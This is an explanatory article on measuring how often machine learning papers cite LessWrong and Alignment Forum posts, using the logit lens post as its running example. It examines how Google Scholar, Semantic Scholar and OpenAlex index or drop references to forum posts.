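# Measuring how often machine learning papers cite LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts

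## What counts as a citation of a forum post?

LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Researchers publish some of their ideas as posts on these sites, sometimes without writing them up as papers, and machine learning papers then cite the posts. These citations are hard to count because citation databases mainly cover papers, and because authors refer to posts in several ways, some of which don't appear in the bibliography.

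### The two forums and their shared post IDs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, started LessWrong in February 2009 and seeded it with older posts from the blog Overcoming Bias, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. A rebuilt site, LessWrong 2.0, entered public beta on 20 September 2017, and its team later built the Alignment Forum. The EA Forum's reference page *AI Alignment Forum* dates the forum's beta to 10 July 2018 and its official launch to 29 October 2018.

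Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the software automatically copies every new Alignment Forum post to LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member of that forum promotes it. A post that is on both sites has the same ID, a fixed string of letters and digits, in both web addresses. Papers that link to different sites may therefore be citing the same post, and counting by site would split its citations. A post cited through a LessWrong link may also be on the Alignment Forum.

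Some posts on the Alignment Forum are dated before it existed, because it replaced an older site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, and took over its content. Most of the post IDs in the examples below have 17 characters, but the ID of *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong*, which seems to have come from the older site, has 24. A search pattern that matches only 17-character IDs would miss it.

### A running example: the logit lens

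The post *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*, published in 2020 under the pseudonym nostalgebraist (post ID AcKRB8wDpdaN6v6ru), shows most of the difficulties of counting citations. It examines GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). In the version examined, a vector of 1,600 numbers passes through 48 layers, each of which modifies it. The model then multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The post applies this last multiplication early, to the vectors in the middle of the network. The results are often readable. GPT-2 tends to have a fair guess at the next token well before its final layer, and the later layers refine it.

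According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, researchers took up the method quickly. They still cite the post itself. For example, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, a November 2026 paper about models that handle both images and text, credits the logit lens to "nostalgebraist, 2020".

### Four ways to use a post

A paper's bibliography is the list of works at its end, and each entry is a reference. A citation index, such as Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, is a database that links papers to the works they cite. It holds a record for each work, and its software tries to match every reference to a record. A DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that publishers register for a work, makes this matching much easier. arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review.

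The plainest way to cite a post is to list it in the bibliography. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, did so in a paper that improves on the logit lens by training a small correction for each layer. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, did so too, in a search for hidden reasoning steps inside a model called Huginn. Authors can also link to a post from a footnote or from the running text, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book, does where it introduces the method. The entries look quite different:

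| Work | Where the link stands | Author given | Year given | Forum named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | Bibliography | nostalgebraist | 2020 | Yes, LessWrong |
| Lu and colleagues | Bibliography | nostalgebraist | 2021 | Only in the link |
| *Agentic Large Language Models* | Footnote | None | None | Only in the link |

The wrong year in the second row may come from a note that nostalgebraist added to the post in May 2021, or from a follow-up notebook from the same year. Belrose and colleagues list that notebook separately as "nostalgebraist (2021)". It is not a forum post, so a search by author name would return a false match. None of the three entries has a DOI, but they all share the post ID. In text extracted from the PDF of Belrose and colleagues, the capital K in the ID has become lowercase, so a search for IDs should ignore case.

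Authors can also name an idea without citing a source for it. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) call this a hidden citation and measure how common it is in physics. They used software to learn the catchphrases that papers use for 343 topics, paired each phrase with the topic's founding paper or papers, and then looked for papers that use the phrase without citing a founding paper. On average, they found 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one, and the ratio was 8.8 for the 1981 paper on cosmological inflation. They treat the figures for single papers as provisional because their method counts hidden citations by topic and then has to divide them among the founding papers.

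Authors may also cite a later work instead. Many of the hidden citations in physics are of this kind. The most common substitute was a review for one topic and a pair of books for another. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues traced closely, around 60% of the hidden citations pointed to a paper that itself cites a founding paper. The logit lens post has many possible substitutes, including the surveys that describe the method and the papers that extended it. Lu and colleagues come close to citing only substitutes. Where they define the method, they cite two papers by Geva and colleagues on related projections. They cite the post only for the finding that a model's prediction improves smoothly from layer to layer.

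A count of citations should include references in bibliographies and links in footnotes or running text, with a separate tally for each. Both are explicit references to the post that anyone can check. The bibliography tally is the one to compare with ordinary citation counts. Adding the links raises the number and requires the full text of the papers. A paper that cites the same post both ways should count once.

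Hidden citations and substitutes belong to a study of influence, which is harder. Finding hidden citations requires a distinctive phrase for each post. "Logit lens" is distinctive and appears in the post's title, but for 78.8% of the 880 founding papers in physics, the catchphrase appears in neither the title nor the abstract, so a list of post titles would be a poor set of search terms. Counting substitutes requires guessing whom the authors meant to credit. A citation count that leaves both out understates the forums' influence on machine learning. We can't estimate by how much from the physics results, because they concern famous papers with 434 explicit citations on average, and few forum posts are comparable.

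### Hosts at which one post can be cited

Even an explicit link can take several forms, because readers can reach the same post at several addresses:

- **lesswrong.com** is the main site, and all three links in the table above lead there.
- **alignmentforum.org** shows the posts that belong to the Alignment Forum.
- **greaterwrong.com** is an alternative site for reading LessWrong. It keeps the post IDs, and a comment under *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* notes that it has an Alignment Forum view as well.
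- **lesserwrong.com** was the domain of the LessWrong 2.0 beta, registered on 30 May 2017. A paper from that period may still carry it.
- **Mirrors** are copies on unrelated sites. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast in which software reads posts aloud, has a version of nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* and describes it as a post on the AI Alignment Forum.

If the count covers older papers, the list should also include links to the old Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, at agentfoundations.org, because Habryka promised in the announcement to forward its addresses to the new site. Shortened links are also a problem because they hide both the host and the post ID. Belrose and colleagues refer to four forum posts and give bit.ly addresses for two of them.

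Links from forum posts and comments are a sign of attention within the forums, but they don't show whether papers cite a post. For example, the GreaterWrong page for *interpreting GPT* ends with a list of dozens of posts and comments that link to it.

### Three quantities

"How often do papers cite the forums?" can mean at least three things.

- **Citations received by one post** is the number of papers that cite it.
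- **Total forum references in a set of papers** adds up every forum reference in every paper, so a paper that cites four posts adds four.
- **Citing-paper share** is the share of papers in a defined set that cite at least one forum post.

In symbols, let $c(p,f)$ be 1 if paper $p$ cites post $f$ and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the set of papers. The citations received by post $f$ are $\sum_{p \in S} c(p,f)$. The total is the sum of that figure over all posts. The citing-paper share is the number of papers with $\sum_f c(p,f) \geq 1$, divided by the number of papers in $S$. (If the count includes footnote links, $c$ is 1 for those as well.)

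The three can disagree about whether citing has grown. Take five invented papers, two from 2021 and three from 2025:

| Paper | Year | Forum posts in its bibliography |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2021 | Logit lens, post X |
| B | 2021 | Post Y |
| C | 2025 | Logit lens, post X |
| D | 2025 | Logit lens |
| E | 2025 | None |

Someone could accurately report growth, stagnation or decline from these data, depending on the measure they chose. Citations of the logit lens post doubled from one in 2021 to two in 2025. The total number of references to forum posts was three in both years, while the share of papers citing a forum post fell from two out of two to two out of three.

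Citations of a single post show how one idea has been taken up over time. The total number of citations is sensitive to a few papers that cite many posts. For example, Belrose and colleagues add four to the total, but only one to the logit lens post's count and one to the number of citing papers. The citing-paper share is the best of the three for measuring how common the habit is among machine learning authors, because it counts each paper once and allows for growth in the number of papers.

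### Which papers are "machine learning papers"?

The share also needs a denominator, and there is no official list of machine learning papers. One option is to use arXiv categories. Every arXiv paper has one primary category and may have others. The paper by Belrose and colleagues has cs.LG, the code for machine learning, as its primary category. But much research on language models is listed primarily under cs.CL (computation and language) or cs.AI (artificial intelligence), so a count of only the papers with cs.LG as their primary category would miss it, including any papers that use the logit lens.

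Another option is to count only papers from named conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the largest in the field. This gives a fixed list of reviewed papers for each year, but it leaves out preprints that never reached one of those conferences and books such as *Agentic Large Language Models*. The remaining option is to use the field label that a citation index attaches to each record. This includes more work, but the count then depends on someone else's classifier and its mistakes.

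The choice of which papers to include affects the result a good deal. If 50 of 1,000 papers on AI safety and interpretability cite a forum post, the share is 5%. Adding 4,000 papers on other machine learning subjects, of which 10 cite a forum post, raises the number of citing papers to 60 but lowers the share to 1.2%. Two studies using these different sets could correctly report 5% and 1.2%. Adding papers can never lower the number of citing papers, but it can raise or lower the share.

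Keeping the definition fixed from year to year does not fully solve this, because the mix of subjects within a category changes. For example, if a quarter of interpretability papers cite a forum post and no other papers do, the citing-paper share doubles from 0.5% to 1% when interpretability grows from 2% to 4% of the category, even though citation habits within each subfield have not changed. Telling a change in habits from a change in the mix requires computing the share within subfields as well as for the whole set.

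## Does Google Scholar count citations of forum posts?

Google Scholar often counts citations of forum posts. When a paper lists a post in its bibliography, Scholar can count the citation even if it has never indexed the post, because its software creates records for works that it has found only in bibliographies. A reliable count is harder to get, because one post's citations may be split across several records and the totals that Scholar shows for a search are rough estimates.

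Older citation indexes, such as Web of Science and Scopus, start from a list of approved sources, mostly journals. *Google Scholar as a data source for research assessment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Orduna-Malea and Martín-Martín, 2018) explains that Scholar works more like Google's ordinary search engine. It crawls the academic web and indexes whatever its software recognises as scholarly, with or without peer review. arXiv is one of its main sources, so it has access to the bibliographies of many machine learning papers. Scholar can pick up a forum post either by crawling the post's own page or by finding the post in a paper's bibliography.

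### When Scholar crawls the post itself

Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a website to consist primarily of scholarly articles, such as journal papers, conference papers, technical reports, dissertations and preprints. News, magazine articles and book reviews don't qualify. Each article needs its own web address, and anyone must be able to see the full text or the author's abstract without signing in. Forum posts meet the conditions on addresses and access, but the condition on content is an obstacle because much of what people post on LessWrong is not research.

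Scholar is less strict in practice. According to Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues, its software looks for documents with the usual structure of a paper (title, authors, abstract, references) and also accepts everything in certain locations, such as university repositories. Both methods let in unusual documents, and researchers have found blogs, web pages and tweets in Scholar. A post with an abstract and a reference list presumably has a better chance of being included than a short informal one.

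Scholar's software then has to work out the page's title, author and date. A website can supply these in meta tags, which are lines in a page's HTML code that readers don't see. Google requires three of them. For the logit lens post they would look like this:

```
<meta name="citation_title" content="interpreting GPT: the logit lens">
<meta name="citation_author" content="nostalgebraist">
<meta name="citation_publication_date" content="2020">
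```

If any of the three is missing, the software treats the page as having no tags and uses the layout instead. It takes the largest text at the top as the title and looks for the authors just before or after it, in slightly smaller text. If the page also displays the site's name, the software can mistake that for the title. Google Scholar warns that if a repository's name replaces its papers' titles, many of the papers may be missing altogether, because it often treats documents with the same title as duplicates.

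Pseudonyms are a smaller problem at this stage. Google Scholar usually excludes documents without authors, according to its *Search Help*, but a username fills the author field. However, Google asks for the first author's full name, and all its examples are names like "John Smith".

Websites outside academia have used the tags successfully. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who also writes on LessWrong, got gwern.net into Scholar by copying a set of tags from Michael Nielsen's websites, which Scholar already covered. The set contained the three required tags and several others, including citation_fulltext_html_url, which Google's guidelines don't mention. Gwern wasn't sure which tags made the difference. Gwern also occasionally merges citations by hand when Scholar has listed one essay as several works.

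But the tags don't guarantee inclusion. In *Google Scholar is not picking up articles*, a thread on a support forum for journal software, the user invisibledragon described a journal whose articles appeared in Scholar only as citations, even though its staff had checked the metadata several times.

### What the forums have done about indexing

*Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts* (Slattery, 2022) reported in November 2022 that Scholar had begun to return posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site of LessWrong about how to do the most good, but under the wrong titles. A commenter, DAOMaxi, who works in search engine optimisation, searched only the forum's domain and got about 48 results. Another commenter, Alexander Saeri, saw similar results for "alignment forum" but none for "less wrong". Erich Grunewald added that Alignment Forum posts had been visible in Scholar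 for some time.

The commenters disagreed about the cause. DAOMaxi thought that Google's software had recognised some posts as scholarly and then misread their titles because the pages had no citation tags. Alex Herwix thought that Scholar had found the posts because academic papers cited them. Both can happen, but DAOMaxi's explanation fits the 48 results better. A search restricted to a domain looks for records with an address on that domain, and a record that comes only from a bibliography normally has no link. Missing tags are also known to cause misread titles.

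JP Addison, who worked on the EA Forum's code, considered adding the tags but worried that Google might treat a mostly non-academic site as spam. DAOMaxi advised putting them on every post and letting Google ignore the unsuitable ones. DAOMaxi was more than 90% confident in this advice but had no source beyond professional experience. Addison had the change ready to deploy by 13 November but did not confirm in the discussion that it had gone live.

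LessWrong was further behind. In a later thread, *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer complained that LessWrong and especially the Alignment Forum lacked a tool for producing citations. One reply offered to review and accept the code if somebody wrote it, and another argued for adding Scholar's tags as well, but both were still proposals.

The figure of 48 is therefore historical, and neither discussion establishes what the three forums do now. Anyone can check by opening a post on each site, viewing the page's HTML source and searching for "citation_title". Even if the tags are there, old errors may remain, because Google Scholar says it usually takes six to nine months to update an existing record, and several years for very large websites.

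### When a citation creates the record

The second route starts from the citing paper, so it doesn't depend on the forums. According to Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues, Scholar extracts a paper's references and looks for each one in its database. If it finds a match, it adds a citation to the cited work. Otherwise, Scholar creates a new record labelled [CITATION], or [C], and links the citing paper to it. When Scholar later finds the work itself on the web, it merges the two into an ordinary entry.

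Google Scholar describes these entries as articles that other articles cite but that it hasn't found online. A forum post can have such an entry even though it is freely available online, because Scholar hasn't indexed its page.

In *Google Scholar will count a blog post as an article*, Martin Eve (2014) found on a personal Scholar profile that Google counted a blog post as an article once somebody had cited it. Eve notes that such posts are not peer reviewed, often have unstable addresses and are often not digitally preserved. This is one observation from one profile, but it is what the matching procedure would produce.

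The procedure works only on references that the software can recognise. Google tells authors to put them under a heading such as "References" or "Bibliography", in a common format and without commentary. A link in a footnote, like the one to the logit lens post in *Agentic Large Language Models*, probably doesn't add to the post's citation count.

Scholar also doesn't check that a cited work exists. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid references, traced a reference in a 2024 security paper to a supposed 2018 journal article that appeared only in Scholar's citation records. Its volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal, and the journal's archive had no such paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of fabricated references in papers at language technology conferences, also found a Scholar entry for a paper that doesn't exist. Authors who copy a reference from such an entry add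 to its citation count. A [CITATION] record that names LessWrong is therefore evidence that a paper's bibliography contains a reference to such a post, but confirming that the post exists requires finding it on the forum.

### Three searches

People who ask Scholar about the forums usually run one of three searches, and each answers a different question:

| Search | Example | Question it answers |
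|---|---|---|
| Site search | site:lesswrong.com | Which posts have a record of their own? |
| "Cited by" number | The figure under the record for the logit lens post | How many documents cite this post? |
| Dated full-text search | "lesswrong.com", limited to 2025 | Which documents from 2025 mention the forum? |

The 48 results from the 2022 site search showed how many EA Forum posts had records, not how many papers cited the forum. A post with a record may have no citations, and a heavily cited post may have only a [CITATION] record that the site search misses.

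### Site searches

A site search misses many documents because Scholar groups copies of a work together. *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*, a guide to the tags, explains that Scholar treats documents with very similar content as one work, even when they are on different websites. It picks one copy as the primary version, and a site search looks only at primary versions. When Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues searched for ResearchGate, a social network where scientists share papers, they found about 2 million documents, while the company claimed to have more than 100 million. They attribute part of the gap to copies that Scholar had filed as secondary versions.

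The same thing can happen to forum posts, since a post can be on several hosts. If Scholar has chosen the Alignment Forum copy as the primary version, a search for site:lesswrong.com will not return the post. Searching each host and combining the lists by title would catch more of these posts, but would still miss any whose primary version is elsewhere, such as on arXiv.

A site count also depends on whether the search includes citation-only records, which users can turn on or off with a checkbox in Scholar. Some of these [CITATION] records belong to a domain, so they can add to its count. For Japan's National Institute of Informatics, which runs large bibliographic databases, Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues got 2.96 million results without these records and 13.3 million with them. Anyone reporting a site count should say which setting they used.

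Google Scholar recommends measuring coverage by looking up several dozen titles, and advises against using site searches. For the Alignment Forum, one could draw 50 posts at random and search for each title in quotation marks. If Scholar had records for 20 of them, its estimated coverage would be 40%, give or take 14 percentage points from sampling error.

### The "Cited by" number

The "Cited by" figure under a record is the closest thing in Scholar to an ordinary citation count. To find it for the logit lens post, one can search for its full title in quotation marks, leaving citation-only records switched on. The search may return more than one record for the post, because some papers give the wrong year and Scholar's software may not match their references with the others. Counting the citations then means combining the "Cited by" lists under all matching records and removing duplicate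 papers.

*GhostCite* reports that sixteen papers at three leading AI conferences cited AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, under a title it never had. Google Scholar showed 220 citations for the wrong title. The study also traced one such error from a leading paper into later papers that had copied the reference. Forum posts are at least as vulnerable to this problem, because they have no DOI to link different versions of a title.

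Author names cause similar problems. *Accuracy of the results*, a page on Anne-Wil Harzing's website about citation analysis, describes records in which Scholar has put the author's name in the title field, so a search by author misses them. A one-word pseudonym such as "nostalgebraist" gives software less information for separating author from title, so a search by title is safer. Authors who post under a username may also appear under their real names in some bibliographies, which could also cause Scholar to split a post's citation count.

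Scholar can also combine citations to different works or editions in one record. Orduna-Malea, Martín-Martín and Delgado López-Cózar (2017), in *Google Scholar and the gray literature*, looked up a set of US guidelines on HIV drugs that Scholar listed only as a [C] record. Of its five citations, three were to earlier editions, one was correct, and they couldn't identify the last. Scholar could similarly merge citations to the logit lens post with those to nostalgebraist's 2021 notebook. When a post also exists as an arXiv paper, Scholar may deliberately combine their citations, since Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* describes collecting the citations to all versions of a work under one entry.

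For citations, Google's documentation describes only references that its software extracts from documents. In the 2022 discussion, DAOMaxi wrote that Google also counts ordinary web links to an article, but gave no evidence. If that were true, the dozens of forum posts and comments that link to *interpreting GPT* could inflate its citation count. Forum posts could still inflate the count, though by less, because Scholar indexes some of them and may treat those with reference lists as citing documents. Removing these posts from the count requires reading the "Cited by" list.

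Any citation count from Google Scholar should include the date it was retrieved, because counts can fall as well as rise. If a citing paper disappears from the web, Scholar stops counting its citation.

### Full-text searches

Only the third search looks for papers that cite any post on the forum. According to Orduna-Malea and colleagues, Scholar matches search words anywhere in a document, including its references. A search for "lesswrong.com" can therefore find both bibliography entries and footnote links. It should return all three works in the previous section's table of logit lens references, if Scholar has their full text and each work prints the address instead of linking to it from other words. The "Cited by" number would probably include only the two that list the post in their bibliographies.

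Some of the mentions the search finds are not citations of a post, though. A paper might analyse LessWrong as an online community or mention recruiting volunteers there. The results may also include forum posts that Scholar has indexed and that link to other forum posts. Adding "-site:lesswrong.com" to the search removes most of these posts, and the other hosts need to be excluded in the same way.

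The search terms also make a large difference. "Less wrong" is an ordinary English phrase, so it brings in unrelated papers. Searching for "Alignment Forum" misses papers that give only a LessWrong link, and searching for "lesswrong.com" misses papers that link only to alignmentforum.org. Searching for both addresses at once with OR is better than adding the totals from two searches, which would count some papers twice. None of these searches finds a reference that gives only an author, a title and a shortened link.

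Orduna-Malea and colleagues showed how far the wording can move a total when they looked for papers from the annual meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) in 2016:

| Search | Results |
|---|---|
| ASCO Annual Meeting, without quotation marks | 138,000 |
| The same, limited to 2015 | 10,400 |
| The same, with quotation marks | 7,860 |
| The name in the "published in" field, without citation-only records | 6,260 |
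| Site search of the meeting's web domain, without a duplicate domain | 3,060 |

The 7,860 documents include both papers presented at the meeting and papers that cite it. The authors wanted only the papers presented there. Someone counting citations of LessWrong wants the citing papers, so the site search at the bottom of the table would be useless to them.

### How far to trust the totals

Google Scholar shows a total above its search results, such as "About 6,260 results". According to Google Scholar, this number is usually an estimate based on searching a small part of the index, and is meant to help people refine their searches.

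Tests have shown that Google Scholar's estimate of the number of results can be inaccurate. *About the size of Google Scholar* (2014) used two nonsense searches, each designed to return nearly everything in the index, and they gave totals of 176 million and 160 million articles. Another search gave a total of 132, but the sixth page of results was empty, so at ten results a page there were at most 50. Switching citation-only records on and off also produced inconsistent totals. *Methods for estimating the size of Google Scholar* (2015) found that the filter for a custom range of years malfunctioned, so totals for searches limited by date may be especially unreliable. It also found that duplicate records inflate the totals.

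These tests are more than ten years old, and Google may have fixed some of the faults, but it still describes the totals as estimates. The 2014 study concluded that the totals are too inaccurate for measuring a single search but good enough for comparing searches. Scholar's coverage also changes, which complicates comparing the same search across years.

For a small set of results, the estimate doesn't matter. One can go to the last page and count what is actually there.

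### Collecting the results

Google Scholar displays at most 1,000 results for any search or "Cited by" list, so a longer list can't be fully counted by hand. Splitting the search into smaller ones gets around this limit. *Can Google Scholar and Mendeley help to assess the scholarly impacts* (2019), a study of dissertations, split its searches by authors' initials. A search for authors with the initial M gave 3,130 matches, which fell to 765 after excluding the initials that earlier searches had covered. Scholar allows only 256 characters in a search, so some searches couldn't exclude every earlier initial, and the study had to delete duplicates afterwards. A forum count could be split by year and then by a common word, with one search requiring the word and another excluding it.

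Google Scholar has no official API through which programs can request data. It does not allow bulk access, and its operators ask people not to run automated searches that violate its robots.txt rules. People who send too many searches have to solve CAPTCHAs and may be blocked temporarily.

Third-party tools help only partly. *Divided by discipline* (2024), a review of research on online sexism, tried and rejected two. Publish or Perish, Harzing's free program for collecting search results, returned at most 1,000 at a time, without abstracts or subject labels. SerpAPI, a commercial service that copies what Scholar displays, returned only fragments of titles and abstracts. Complete abstracts matter less for a citation count, but subject labels would help identify the machine learning papers.

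More importantly for this purpose, Scholar doesn't show a paper's reference list, as Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues note, although its software must have extracted one. A search result therefore can't confirm that a paper cites a forum post. Someone has to check the papers themselves, or at least a random sample of them.

Such a sample gives the precision of the search, meaning the share of its results that are correct. Its recall, the share of all citing papers that it finds, requires a separate list of papers already known to cite the forum. With both, a rough correction is possible. If a search returns $n$ papers, with precision $P$ and recall $R$, the estimated number of citing papers is

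$$\hat{N} = \frac{n \times P}{R}.$$

Suppose a search for one year returns 900 papers. If 80 of 100 papers sampled from the results cite a forum post, and the search finds 30 of 50 papers already known to cite one, the estimate is 900 × 0.8 / 0.6, or 1,200 papers. The 50 known papers must come from a source other than Scholar and resemble citing papers in general. If they all come from well-known AI safety groups that format their references carefully, the measured recall will be too high and the estimate too low.

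## What do Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex do with a reference to a forum post?

In Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, a forum post can receive citations only if it has its own record, and most posts probably don't. OpenAlex drops references to posts without records. Semantic Scholar seems to keep the text of some of these references, but it still provides no citation count for the posts. Google Scholar, by contrast, creates a record from the reference itself.

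### A citation needs two records

The Allen Institute for AI launched Semantic Scholar in 2015 as a free search engine for research papers. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes the search engine's data as a graph, in which each paper is a point and each citation is a line from one paper to another. In January 2023 the graph had about 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citations.

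OpenAlex stores citations in much the same way. According to the *Citations* page of its documentation, each record has a list of the records that the work cites and a count of the records that cite it.

Suppose 40 papers list the logit lens post in their bibliographies, and an index has records for the papers but not for the post. The index then can't store any of the 40 references as citations. Adding a record for the post later wouldn't be enough, because the software would also have to match the 40 bibliographies again.

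### How OpenAlex processes a reference

The nonprofit OurResearch released OpenAlex in January 2022 to replace Microsoft Academic Graph, a similar database that Microsoft had discontinued. By mid-2026 it had 322 million works. Its documentation describes what happens to a reference:

1. When OpenAlex creates a record for a paper, it takes the reference list from the source of the record. This is often Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs for publishers and collects information about their publications. If the paper is open access, OpenAlex can also extract references from the PDF.
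2. It compares each reference with its existing records. It tries the DOI first, which it considers highly reliable. If there is no DOI, it uses other bibliographic details, which it considers less reliable.
3. If it finds a match, it links the two records. If it doesn't have the cited work, it drops the reference.

The paper by Belrose and colleagues is free on arXiv, so OpenAlex should be able to extract its reference to the logit lens post from the PDF even if no other source supplies it. The reference has no DOI, so OpenAlex has to match it to a record using details such as the title and author. If the post has no record, OpenAlex leaves the reference out of the paper's list without indicating that a forum post is missing. The paper cites four forum posts, so the list could be four items shorter than the printed one.

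The reference in the paper by Lu and colleagues goes through the same steps, but it gives the wrong year, which could make it harder to match even if the post has a record. The link in *Agentic Large Language Models* is in a footnote, so it probably doesn't go through these steps.

OpenAlex's *2024 in Review* (2024) reports that OpenAlex began extracting references from PDFs and matching references without DOIs that year. Comparing a 2023 copy of the database with a 2026 copy could therefore show new citations of old posts that are due only to better software. A study of citation growth should use one copy of the database for all years, and check that the new extraction and matching have also been applied to older papers' PDFs.

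### Which posts could have an OpenAlex record?

Besides Crossref, the sources OpenAlex lists include PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and HAL, a French archive of research papers. Since 2024 it has also taken records from DataCite, which registers DOIs mainly for data repositories and archives. A post that exists only on LessWrong would not normally be in any of these.

Some posts could still have records in OpenAlex, because it inherited much of its data from Microsoft Academic Graph, and unusual documents may have come with it. To check for a particular post, one can search OpenAlex for the exact title and open the result to make sure it isn't a paper with the same title.

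Google Scholar recommends testing coverage by looking up several dozen titles, and the same test works here. If none of 50 randomly chosen posts had a record, the share of all posts with one would probably be below 6%. (If the share were 6%, a sample of 50 would miss them all about one time in twenty.) The most cited posts are worth checking separately because they affect the count most and are more likely to have been archived somewhere.

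### What a DOI would change

A post can enter these databases through a DOI. Rogue Scholar, an archive of science blogs that started in 2023, registers DOIs for blog posts. By June 2026, it had archived 50,000 posts from 192 blogs, including Crossref's own. Crossref's *scholarly blogs and their place in the research nexus* explains that organisations registering DOIs must keep the content available for persistent linking, so Crossref had to make sure its posts would survive even if its website went offline. It chose to use Rogue Scholar instead of building its own archive.

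Registering a DOI for a post can help find citations made before the DOI existed. In August 2025, the blog archive Rogue Scholar reported that Crossref had found 22 citations of posts on Open Access News, a blog that stopped in 2010 and joined the archive only in 2025. Crossref can match a post's web address in a reference list to its DOI, even if the reference doesn't include the DOI. If LessWrong registered DOIs for its posts today, Crossref might find some citations from earlier years in the same way.

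Rogue Scholar notes that OpenAlex shows citations of a post on Crossref's blog, so it evidently has no general rule against showing citations of blog posts.

But it's unclear how well this would work for machine learning. Rogue Scholar had found 1,370 citations of its posts by August 2025, and classified them by the type of work that cites the post:

| Citing work | Citations |
|---|---|
| Journal article | 648 |
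| Blog post | 460 |
| Preprint | 117 |
| Book chapter | 117 |
| Conference paper | 12 |
| Book | 7 |
| Other | 9 |

Machine learning researchers publish mostly preprints and conference papers, which together make up only 9% of this list. The blogs' subjects may explain part of that, but Crossref is also likely to miss citations. It finds one only if the reference includes a DOI or web address and the publisher has made the reference list openly available. arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite, so registering an arXiv paper's DOI doesn't send its bibliography to Crossref.

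Crossref has also lost citations through its own error. Publishers label each reference they send with a key, and Crossref found that it had left out references it had matched because their keys were blank.

Forum authors can already get a DOI by uploading a copy of a post to Zenodo, a free repository that registers DOIs with DataCite. This may give the post an OpenAlex record, though Rogue Scholar described OpenAlex's support for blog posts with DataCite DOIs as limited. The DOI would also belong to the Zenodo copy, while most papers would presumably still cite the LessWrong address. OpenAlex would then have to match those references by title and author, as it does for works without a DOI. Even if a DOI were registered for the LessWrong address, OpenAlex might not match it to references that link to the same post on the Alignment Forum.

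### How Semantic Scholar reads and links a bibliography

Semantic Scholar has more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv, publishers and its own web crawler. According to Kinney and colleagues, these sources usually supply only basic details such as the title, authors, venue and date, often with a link to a PDF. Its software therefore has to get most of the bibliography from the PDF, which is difficult because a PDF describes where to print characters but not what they mean.

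The software first converts the PDF to plain text, identifying where words begin and end and what order they come in. A vision model then draws boxes around the paragraphs, tables and figures in an image of each page. Another model labels pieces of text as titles, authors, section headings, bibliography entries and so on. Finally, the software splits each bibliography entry into its parts.

Semantic Scholar links an entry to a paper by comparing the entry with its existing records. Kinney and colleagues write that this step uses "fuzzy text-matching heuristics on title and authors", meaning rules that tolerate small differences. They expected that they could later adapt the trained model that already merges duplicate records of a paper, so the current method may be different.

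Under the method they describe, the wrong year in Lu and colleagues' reference to the logit lens post shouldn't matter, because the software doesn't compare years. It doesn't compare web addresses either, so it doesn't use the post ID. But "interpreting GPT: the logit lens" is a distinctive title, so if the post has a record, the software has a good chance of matching both references to it.

### What happens to references that Semantic Scholar can't link?

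The documentation doesn't settle this. A copy of the Semantic Scholar API's specification posted by alexandreteles, *Semantic Scholar API (Academic Graph)*, shows that the API can return a paper's references, each with details of the cited paper and snippets of the text that mentions it. The specification describes the cited paper's ID as "always included", which, taken literally, would mean that the API returns only references that have a record in Semantic Scholar.

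Other evidence suggests that Semantic Scholar keeps more than that. KTH Library's *This function retrieves Semantic Scholar data for a paper given its identifier* describes a tool with an option to include "unknown" references, off by default. In *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?*, Haupka (2025) had to separate out the references that refer to other items in the database when counting those in Semantic Scholar's data. Neither source explains exactly what unlinked entries contain, but Semantic Scholar seems to store at least some of them.

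Storing an entry is different from creating a record for the cited work, which Google Scholar does. Kinney and colleagues describe no step in Semantic Scholar's software that creates such a record, and the API specification doesn't mention one. A post could still get a record in another way, such as through the web crawler. Users can also edit the lists of papers on their own author pages, and staff make corrections when people email them.

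One can test this on a real post. The API can look up a work by its web address, but only for addresses on five sites, none of which is a forum. The easier way is to start from a paper that is known to cite the post. For the logit lens, one would request the references of the paper by Belrose and colleagues and look for the title of the post:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The title appears with a paper ID | The post has a record, or the software has linked the reference to the wrong work |
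| The title appears without an ID | Semantic Scholar read the reference but couldn't link it |
| The title doesn't appear | The software misread the bibliography, or the API left the reference out |

In the first case, the next step is to open the record and check that it is the post. Repeating the request for the paper by Lu and colleagues would then show whether both references lead to the same record.

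The third result is the least informative. Haupka found articles whose references were on Semantic Scholar's website but missing from the API. For other articles, the API returned a notice that the publisher had removed the references.

If unlinked references do appear with their titles, one could count citations by collecting the references of every paper in a chosen set and searching them for the titles of forum posts, whether or not the posts have records. Semantic Scholar also offers its references as a download, but Haupka reports that the file is about a terabyte, and he used a computing cluster to process it. Semantic Scholar's separate corpus of full texts is another possible starting point.

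### When a paper names the forum as the author

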